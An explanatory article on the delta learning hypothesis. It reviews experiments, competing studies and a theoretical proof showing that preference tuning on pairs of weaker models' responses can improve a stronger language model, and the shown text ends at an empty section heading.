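# The Delta Learning Hypothesis: Improving Language Models with Pairs of Weak Responses

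## What is the delta learning hypothesis, and what did its first tests show?

The delta learning hypothesis is that a language model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response over a weaker one, even when it already writes better responses than either, and even when copying the better of the two would make it worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University proposed and tested the idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025).

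Geng and colleagues' lead example uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The student (the model being trained) was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute that solves 76.0% of the problems. Its training responses came from two smaller Meta models, Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7%, and Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 44.4%. Training the student to imitate the 3B model's responses lowered its score to 70.3%, and training it to imitate the 1B model's lowered it to 46.4%. When they instead trained the student to prefer the 3B model's response to the 1B model's, its score rose to 81.5%, almost six points above the better of the two Llama models.

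The 3B model is only slightly weaker than the student on this benchmark, and it probably solves some problems that the student gets wrong. A few of its responses could therefore have helped in the ordinary way, by showing the student how to do something it could not. One of the experiments below rules this out.

### Imitation and comparison

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Supervised finetuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make given responses to a set of prompts more probable. It does this by minimizing the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Over a whole dataset, this loss is lowest when the model reproduces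 the responses in the same proportions as the data, including their mistakes. Training can therefore pull a student that starts above the level of its data down toward that level, which fits the student's score of 46.4% after copying a model that scored 44.4%.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The delta is the difference in quality between the two responses. Usually a judge, either a person or another language model, decides which response gets which label. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the student's model family, describes this arrangement.

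Developers used to train a separate reward model on such pairs and then optimise the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

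Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the student close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

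The margin is the expression inside $\sigma$. At the start of training, the student and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the margin is zero for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the margin becomes $\beta \log 2$. The margin is the same if training instead halves the rejected response's probability and leaves the chosen one unchanged, or if it cuts the chosen response to half its original probability and the rejected one to a quarter. The loss is also the same in all three cases, because it depends only on how far the two probabilities have moved relative to each other. The loss can therefore fall without the student becoming more likely to write the chosen response, whereas SFT trains the student to write that response more often.

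Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the push is strongest for pairs the student still ranks in the wrong order. Where the two responses agree, the pushes cancel. If both open with the same sentence, for example, its log-probability is added to the margin once and subtracted once. A flaw common to both responses can also cancel, though less exactly. This suggests one way a weak response could be useful in a pair even if imitating it would harm the student.

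All the DPO runs described here use a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, so that long responses do not dominate. In tests for *Tulu 3*, the best run with this variant averaged 57.3 across benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 55.7 for the model before any preference tuning.

### What the hypothesis claims

Geng and colleagues state the idea in terms of a utility function $\mu(x, y)$, which gives the value of response $y$ to prompt $x$. It can stand for human preference or for anything else one wishes to increase. For a student $M$, the hypothesis says that there exist natural preference pairs with $\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$ that meet two conditions:

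1. The utility of the chosen response is no higher than what $M$ can already achieve, so that SFT on it hurts $M$ or at best does not help.
2. Preference tuning on the pair improves $M$ beyond $\mu(x, y_c)$.

The intuition is that the delta indicates a direction of improvement, which a strong student can follow beyond the quality of the chosen response. Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier.

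The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one convincing case would establish it and failures with other pairs would not refute it. It does not imply that every positive delta helps, and the same paper reports pairs with a positive delta that made a student worse. A slide deck by Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, makes a bolder claim about preference data in general, that "relative gap matters more than top absolute quality." Testing that claim requires experiments that vary the gap and the quality of the chosen response separately. The three early tests examined whether the effect occurs at all and whether the delta causes it, but did not vary these two factors separately.

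### Responses from an older generation of models

The first test began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many language models answer the same kinds of prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers. Geng and colleagues removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between anonymous models. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. The highest-rated remaining model was Vicuna-33B, at 1091, and the others included Alpaca-7B and the Llama 2 chat models. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring remaining response as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. They named the resulting dataset UltraFeedback-Weak.

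They trained two students on it, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (rated 1103) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (rated 1176), and averaged each student's scores over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. The 8B student averaged 63.9 before training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B student averaged 57.8 before training, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

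Imitation caused large losses on some benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a student's answers with another model's, the 8B student dropped from 24.9 to 8.9. The gain from DPO is much smaller, 0.6 of a point on average, and more than half of it comes from IFEval alone, which checks whether a response obeys explicit formatting instructions. Scores on general reasoning and coding fell slightly.

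The responses came from weak models, but GPT-4 picked the best of several candidates for each prompt, so some of what the student gained may have come from GPT-4's judgement. The model that wrote the chosen response also varied from prompt to prompt, so on a given prompt that response might still have been better than the student's own. For a clean test, Geng and colleagues needed a quality they could count.

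### Bold headings

The researchers defined $\mu$ as the number of bold section headings in a response, which makes it clear which response is better and whether the student has surpassed it. The student was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and each prompt ended with a request to include bolded sections. To make the training data, the researchers had the same model answer under a stricter instruction to include an exact number of sections, checked the count with a program, and collected 16,384 examples. Because one model wrote every response, the number of headings should be nearly the only systematic difference within a pair.

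| Training | Average headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with fewer headings than the student's usual 5.9 lowered the count, as one would expect. DPO on pairs drawn from the same low range raised it nearly fourteenfold. The last two rows are controls. If DPO simply made this student fonder of headings, the reversed pairs would have raised the count too, and they almost abolished headings instead. If exposure to these prompts and to bold text were enough, the pairs with equal counts would have had an effect, and they moved the average by 0.2. That leaves the delta, and its sign, as the cause. (Imitation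 is not perfectly tidy either: copying responses with nine headings produced almost 25.)

The hypothesis does not fully explain the figure of 81, since the student was trained on responses with at most three headings. In one sample, an answer to a question about graph theory went from 5 headings to 89, with nearly every word in bold as its own heading. That answer scores very well on the chosen measure, but no reader would want it.

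This follows from the loss function. The term $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ is 0.69 when the margin is zero, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero. However clearly the student already favours three headings over two, favouring them more still lowers the loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set the probability of each response freely. In that case, the loss approaches its minimum only as the probability of the rejected responses approaches zero. The chosen responses need only keep some probability, and the rest can go to responses that never appeared in the data. The constant $\beta$ is meant to keep the student near its starting point, but here it changes only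 how fast the student moves, not where it ends up. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the same argument to mathematics, where right and wrong solutions often share most of their tokens and pushing too hard against the wrong ones can degrade the whole model.

A pair supplies a direction but no stopping point. Because the loss does not tie the student to the chosen response, the student can surpass that response, but it can also degrade into nonsense. Something other than the pair has to limit how far the student moves. Geng and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data at low learning rates, and picked the learning rate and $\beta$ by results on held-out examples. When the task was to produce headings, more always counted as better, so that selection did not favour restraint. A broad set of benchmarks is a better guard,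 since a student that drifts into gibberish will fail them.

### The student against its smaller sibling

Headings are a matter of style, and a student might learn a one-dimensional trait more easily than general quality, so the third test returned to the eight benchmarks. Its design also addresses the doubt about the GSM8K example. Geng and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 finetuning data and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer them, taking the most probable token at each step. They used these answers as the chosen responses and answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the rejected ones. The 8B model was also the student. No judge compared the responses. The larger model's response always counted as the better one, although on some prompts the smaller model must have done as well or better.

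Under this arrangement, the student never sees a chosen response better than one it would have written itself. DPO still raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The two DPO runs used the same prompts and responses but swapped which response was labeled as chosen. Neither the prompts nor preference tuning in general can therefore explain why one run helped and the other hurt.

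Although the training data here matched the student's ability exactly, SFT still lowered the student's score by 1.2 points, which Geng and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting. Some of the 7.8 points that the same student lost in the first test, on UltraFeedback-Weak, may also come from further SFT on an already finished model, and the rest from the weakness of the responses.

The gain of 0.4 is small and the published averages have no error bars, so the result calls for caution. HumanEval+, the coding benchmark, contains 164 problems, so the student's improvement there, from 81.6 to 82.2, amounts to about one problem. On BIG-Bench Hard, the general reasoning benchmark, the score fell from 72.7 to 71.4 with the correctly labelled pairs, but only to 72.1 with the reversed ones. IFEval rose with both labellings, though more with the correct one. The evidence for a real effect is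 that most benchmarks rose with the correct labels and fell with the reversed ones. The learning rate and $\beta$ were also tuned on GSM8K alone, so the other seven scores did not influence which settings were chosen.

Earlier training may partly explain why the Llama 3 Instruct models gained only fractions of a point, while Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 5.5 points on GSM8K. Meta had already trained the Llama models with DPO, which left less for further preference tuning to improve. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had only been trained to imitate example responses.

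## Can pairs from two small models replace data built with stronger ones?

The first tests showed that the effect exists, though the finished Llama models gained little from it. To see whether the effect has practical use, Geng and colleagues removed the strong models from an existing recipe that relies on them and compared the results.

### Two recipes for the same prompts

The recipe that uses stronger models came from Tülu 3. For each prompt, its developers drew four models at random from a pool that included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and had each write a response. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. The final mix for the 8B model holds 271,409 pairs. In 19,444 of them, the model being trained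 wrote one of the responses, because trials for Tülu 3 had shown that including its own output helped.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They again used the size heuristic instead of a judge, taking every chosen response from one small model and every rejected one from the next smaller model in the same family. This saves about $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation, and when a 3B model writes the chosen responses, generating the data takes about 6% of the original computation. The chosen responses are somewhat worse, however. GPT-4o gave those from Qwen 2.5 3B an average score of 3.98, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data.

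The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | many models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the Tülu 3 data, but their 0.4-point lead in average score is not evidence that they beat it. Nearly all of the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the student scored 36.1 with the Qwen pairs and 32.8 with the Tülu 3 data. On the other ten benchmarks, the student averaged 66.1 with either dataset. The Qwen pairs' overall average of 63.4 is also the best of five runs with different random seeds. For comparison, the scores of five 8B SFT runs in *Tulu 3* that differed only in their seed spanned 0.3 points.

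The student had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o responses during SFT, so pairs from small models replace data built with stronger ones only in the preference stage.

### How weak the chosen models were

Qwen 2.5 3B has a slightly higher average score than the student, so it is hardly a weak teacher. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and the student scores 31.2. The other two models that supplied chosen responses also beat the student on MATH, with 39.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 41.6 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The student could therefore have improved on MATH just by imitating the chosen responses.

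The Qwen 1.5B pairs are the stricter test. Their chosen model averages 11.4 points less than the student and scores below it on nine of the eleven benchmarks. The student improved on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, for instance, it went from 76.0 to 79.8 although the chosen model manages only 66.2. Leaving out MATH shrinks the average gain from about 2 points to 1.35, which is modest but still a gain. (The chosen model's average may exaggerate its weakness a little. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, it scores 14.1 while the even smaller 0.5B model scores 25.3, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than with reading.)

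Geng and colleagues also read through pairs from the best dataset and found that the larger model's advantage varied from pair to pair. In a word problem about leftover cupcakes, Qwen 3B correctly answered four, while Qwen 1.5B left out the teacher and the teacher's aide and answered six. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail or explained an answer that the smaller one only stated. The small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which probably explains why the rejected responses are longer on average than the chosen ones (777 tokens versus 709).

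### What governs the gain

Geng and colleagues tested this more systematically by training the student on data from every pairing of the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5B to 72B parameters. That made 21 datasets, all with the same 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model, and the delta of a pairing is the difference between its two models' average ratings.

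The student's score rose with the delta up to about 0.55 on the five-point scale and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Those data and the pairs with Qwen 3B chosen over Qwen 1.5B both lie beyond the point where the curve flattens, which would explain why two such different recipes performed about equally well. The pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model helped less than their delta predicts. Geng and colleagues attribute this to Qwen 1.5B being the only chosen model far weaker than the student.

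To test how much the quality of the chosen responses matters, "The Delta Learning Hypothesis" paired each chosen model with the rejected model that had worked best with it. Gains from DPO grew as the chosen model approached the student's level, but hardly grew beyond that. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and SFT on the 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen. This comparison shows only the best result for each chosen model, so a practitioner who has to pick the rejected model in advance may do worse.

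The student got worse when the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones came from either the 32B or the 14B model. In both runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

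The 21 datasets come from only seven models, so delta and chosen quality do not vary independently. A large delta requires a strong chosen model or a very weak rejected one. The delta here is also an average difference between two models. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) calls this the generator-level delta and distinguishes it from the sample-level delta, the difference within a single pair, which can vary enormously between pairs from the same two models. The 0.55 threshold can therefore help in choosing models, but not in deciding whether to keep a particular pair.

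Further runs changed the labels, the training algorithm and the student model. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size heuristic on 80.5% of them. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 with the heuristic. SimPO, a preference-tuning method that needs no reference model, reached 62.4 on the original labels. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another student from the Allen Institute, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs. It reached 54.8 with the judged data the institute had built for it, in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's. The result therefore held for a second student, though one of similar size and origin.

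### The case for better chosen responses

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same Tülu student and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst.

In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, raising the chosen response from low to best quality lifted the student's AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst one. Changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5 when the chosen response was always the best one. A second experiment separated the quality of the chosen response from the quality gap between the two responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 or 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was roughly constant,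 while a wider gap added 0.8 or 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

Pan and colleagues back this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities of response $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the chosen distribution. They infer that one should not expect the trained model to become much better than its chosen responses.

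The formula does not impose that ceiling in general, so a student can in principle overtake its data. Suppose 40% of the chosen responses are correct, compared with 20% of the rejected responses and 20% of the student's own. If all correct responses are treated alike, and all wrong responses are treated alike, $\beta = 1$ raises the student's accuracy to 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in training, the formula raises the ratios to the tenth power, which takes the student's accuracy above 99%. Real training stops long before that optimum.

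The saturation result partly reconciles the two studies. If the gap stops mattering beyond some size, an experiment with only wide gaps will find that widening them does little. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen response matters as long as it is below the student's level, and some of the lower tiers may be below that level. Neither point can be checked, because the reward model's scores can't be converted into GPT-4o's ratings. The low-over-worst pairs from UltraFeedback even look like delta learning, since they improved the student on four of five benchmarks.

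Results still conflict on how much it helps to use chosen responses better than the student's own. Much of the conflict may be due to AlpacaEval 2. In the comparison where better chosen responses added 8.7 points on that benchmark, they added 0.7 on GSM8K and 3.1 on IFEval, and an average over eleven benchmarks would dilute such an effect. The training also differed, since Pan and colleagues used ordinary DPO for two passes over the data, without normalizing for response length.

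### When the student can learn style instead

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which used many models and an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with single-pair data, in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. They tried five pairs: Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

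The table shows the change in each student's average score. The last column belongs to a later experiment, described below.

| Student | Many models, with judge | Single pairs, averaged | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

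The judged data did better than the average single pair for every student. Two other students, Qwen1.5 7B Chat and Aya 23 8B, also did worse with the Qwen3 4B pair, the only single pair they were trained on, than with the judged data. Mistral is the only partial exception, because the Gemma pair alone improved it by 0.80 points, more than the judged data did.

Curci and colleagues trace the failure to habits of style. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only whether each response has bold text can guess which is the chosen one. If exactly one response has it, they pick that one, and otherwise they toss a coin. They are right with probability

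$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the rejected model uses the feature more, they reverse the rule, so in general

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With bold text in 80% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones, only the chosen response has bold text in $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ of pairs. Both or neither have it in another 0.38, and a coin toss picks the chosen response in half of those, for a total of 75%.

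By the same formula, correctness alone would predict the label only about 56% of the time on GSM8K problems, of which Qwen 2.5 3B solves 77.7% and the 1.5B model 66.2%. A stylistic habit can easily predict it better. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because their habits stay the same. A feature that seems uninformative on average can also predict the label within one kind of prompt, for example if the larger model uses it more in mathematics and less in coding. When many models write the responses and any of them may supply the chosen one, such differences tend to cancel, unless better models share a habit, such as writing longer responses.

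The formula establishes that a shortcut is available. Whether students take it is an empirical matter, on which Curci and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected GSM8K responses by eleven formatting features, such as bullet points and boxed answers, with length left out. Its AUROC was 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for a second pair, which they selected as an extreme case. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance.)

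They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which the student's probabilities have shifted in favour of the chosen response. It was about 27% higher for the single pairs than for the other data, even though the single pairs improved the benchmarks less. This would happen if students learned to recognise which model wrote each response. But a large difference in quality between the two models would also make the labels easy to learn, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

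The nine-model experiment tests the explanation indirectly. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. For three students, this closed between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap to the judged data without using a judge, but it did not help Mistral. Most of the improvement was on IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B Chat gained 9.1 points there but lost 3.1 on GSM8K. The new data also changed which models wrote the responses and how good the responses were, so greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

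### Why the two sets of results conflict

OLMo 2 offers the closest comparison, because both teams trained an SFT-only student from that family. With Qwen 2.5 pairs, the 7B student of Geng and colleagues gained 7.1 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on IFEval. With the five pairs of Curci and colleagues, the 1B student gained 0.5 and lost 0.3. The choice of benchmarks therefore cannot explain the whole conflict. Nor can the loss function, since both teams used length-normalised DPO with $\beta$ set to 5 or 10. Several other things differ:

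| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 7B and 8B, SFT only | 1B, SFT only; six chat models of 1.5B to 8B |
| Models writing the pairs | Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 | Qwen3, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 |
| Chosen responses | Shorter than rejected | Longer for Qwen3 and Gemma 2, about equal for OLMo 2 |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | Some among the rejected | Discarded |
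| Training | One pass, batches of 32 | 1,000 steps, batches of 128 |

Length may matter in two ways. In the Qwen3 4B pairs, the chosen response is the longer one 82% of the time, so the student can learn the easy but useless rule of writing longer responses. In Geng and colleagues' data, some rejected responses ramble until they reach the length limit, and learning to avoid those has some value. But length cannot explain why the OLMo 2 pairs failed with the 1B student, because the responses in those pairs differ little in length.

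The strength of the rejected model may also explain why three pairs lowered the 1B student's average. The rejected model in these pairs was either OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which solves 67% of GSM8K problems, or Gemma 2 9B, which solves 80%. The student solves 52%. Training therefore lowered the probability of responses that were often better than the student's own, much as it did with the harmful 72B pairings. In the main runs of Geng and colleagues, every rejected model averaged well below the student.

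Learning rates may also have contributed. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often harmed students at learning rates that worked well for the judged data. They added lower rates to their search only after running the initial experiments and some of the later ones. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

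## How can two weaker models improve a stronger one, and how far could such supervision go?

Language models are too complicated for anyone to prove that a particular preference pair will help them. Geng and colleagues therefore studied logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and proved that two teacher models can improve a student model that outperforms both of them.

### The proof

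Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the task is to label it 0 or 1. The correct label is 1 when $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$. Here $\theta^*$ is a list of $d$ weights, and the brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. One can picture $\theta^*$ as an arrow. The correct label depends on which side of the plane perpendicular to that arrow the input falls. A model is another arrow $\theta$ that labels inputs by the same rule, and it errs on the inputs that lie between its plane and the true one. Its accuracy therefore depends only on the angle between the two arrows:

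$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*)$$

The student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher have cosines $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. The chosen teacher must be better than the rejected one, so $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, but both may be worse than the student. For each input, the two teachers' labels, $y_c$ and $y_r$, form the preference pair. These are pseudo-labels, since nobody checks them against the truth. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one. The loss is simpler than DPO's and has no reference model.

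For a single input, the update to the student is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. It is zero wherever the teachers agree. To find the average update, consider all the inputs that one teacher labels 1. They lie on one side of that teacher's plane and spread evenly in every sideways direction, so the sideways parts cancel and their average points along the teacher's own arrow. Subtracting one teacher's average from the other's gives the direction in which the student moves:

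$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive as long as the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, however bad both are.

The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three arrows, each scaled to length 1, that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. A small step along $v$ improves the student if

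$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves because less remains to correct. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. It grows if the chosen teacher shares the student's mistakes. It shrinks, and can turn negative, if the rejected teacher shares them, because moving away from that teacher removes some of those mistakes.

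The condition is likely to hold in high dimensions. With $d = 2$, only one line is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so the errors of any two models point in either the same or opposite directions. With thousands of dimensions, two randomly drawn error directions are almost perpendicular. Their typical overlap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ while the useful signal stays the same size, so the signal outweighs the harmful overlap for most randomly drawn pairs of teachers. The last step of the proof shows that training on random batches stays close to the average update if the learning rate is small, the batches are large and training stops early enough.

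### A student at 80% and teachers at 70% and 60%

Geng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309, so the useful signal is $(0.588 - 0.309)(1 - 0.809^2) \approx 0.096$. The labels are very noisy. If the teachers make unrelated errors, they disagree on 44% of inputs, and the chosen label is correct in only 61% of those cases.

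The paper's formula guarantees that at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student once $d$ exceeds about 1,600, though the paper states the threshold as 2,000. This guarantee is cautious, since the threshold drops to a little over 60 dimensions if the overlap is treated as normally distributed.

The possible gain is tiny, however. Suppose the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular to one another, and let $\varphi$ be the student's angle to the truth. The smallest angle it can reach by moving along $v$ then satisfies

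$$\cot^2\varphi_{\text{best}} = \cot^2\varphi_0 + \frac{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)^2}{2-\alpha_c^2-\alpha_r^2}$$

In the example, the angle falls from 36° to a minimum of 35.65°, which raises accuracy from 80% to a peak of 80.2%. The student, whose arrow has length 1, reaches this peak after moving 0.076 along $v$. Its accuracy is back to 80% at a distance of 0.157 and down to 71% at a distance of 1. If training continues indefinitely, its accuracy approaches 57%, which is lower than the worse teacher's. A larger delta helps only a little. If the rejected teacher guesses at random, the best reachable accuracy is 80.8%.

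By comparison, Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 5.5 points on GSM8K from a pair of weaker Llama models. The proof shows why training can move a model in the right direction, but not why language models gain so much. One possible reason is that a language model has already learned much that it does not use reliably, so training it in roughly the right direction can bring out more than the pair contains.

The assumption of random errors is also doubtful, since language models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier test where Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling, shared mistakes may even have been necessary. When the student is its own chosen teacher, the condition becomes

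$$\kappa = \alpha_0\langle e_0, e_r\rangle - \alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2) > 0$$

If the student's errors are unrelated to those of the rejected teacher, the student can't improve when that teacher does better than chance. It can improve only if the two models share enough mistakes that moving away from the teacher also means moving away from those mistakes. Related models from the same developer plausibly share enough of them.

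### What reasoning pairs contain

The classifier's labels are either right or wrong, but worked solutions also vary in the quality of their reasoning, whatever their final answers. *Decomposing the Delta* examines which of these differences matter, with Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-8B as the student and mathematics problems as prompts.

The first experiment compared two sets of preference pairs. One used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the chosen responses and incorrect ones as the rejected responses. The other used solutions from s1-7B as chosen and s1-3B as rejected, both small reasoning models, without checking any answers. DPO on either set improved the student by a similar amount, whereas SFT on the s1-7B solutions made it worse. The student is clearly stronger than s1-7B on hard problems, solving 61.0% of those in the 2024 AIME competition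 compared with 18.5%, but it is weaker on GSM8K, at 87.6% against 91.5%.

In a second experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote all the solutions, and the researchers built pairs from every combination of right and wrong answers. The student's mathematics score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Preferring a right answer to a wrong one worked best and preferring one wrong answer to another worked worst, but even preferring a wrong answer to a right one helped. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning.

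It may also be that part of the gain does not come from the delta. The paper describes no rule for deciding which of two wrong solutions to prefer. If the order was arbitrary, the average delta in those pairs was zero, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect an improvement. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which makes small apparent gains over the starting model more likely. A run with randomly assigned labels would help separate these explanations.

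A third experiment selected pairs by their sample-level delta. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored solutions from s1-32B and s1-3B on five aspects of reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. When trained on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one aspect, the student scored within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached on hard mathematics with all 16,500 pairs. Selecting by the coherence of steps worked most consistently, though 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by that measure were also in the top 1,000 for coherence of the overall strategy. The experiment included no random subset of 5,000 pairs for comparison, so any 5,000 might have been enough. The selection method also uses a large model as a judge, which the original recipe was meant to avoid.

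Widening the ability gap between the two models had little effect on mathematics but steadily improved results in science and coding. The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, so a wider gap also meant a stronger chosen model. The largest chosen model, Nemotron-49B, is much stronger than the student in science and coding, so better chosen responses may account for some of the improvement.

### Labels, rankings and changes in probability

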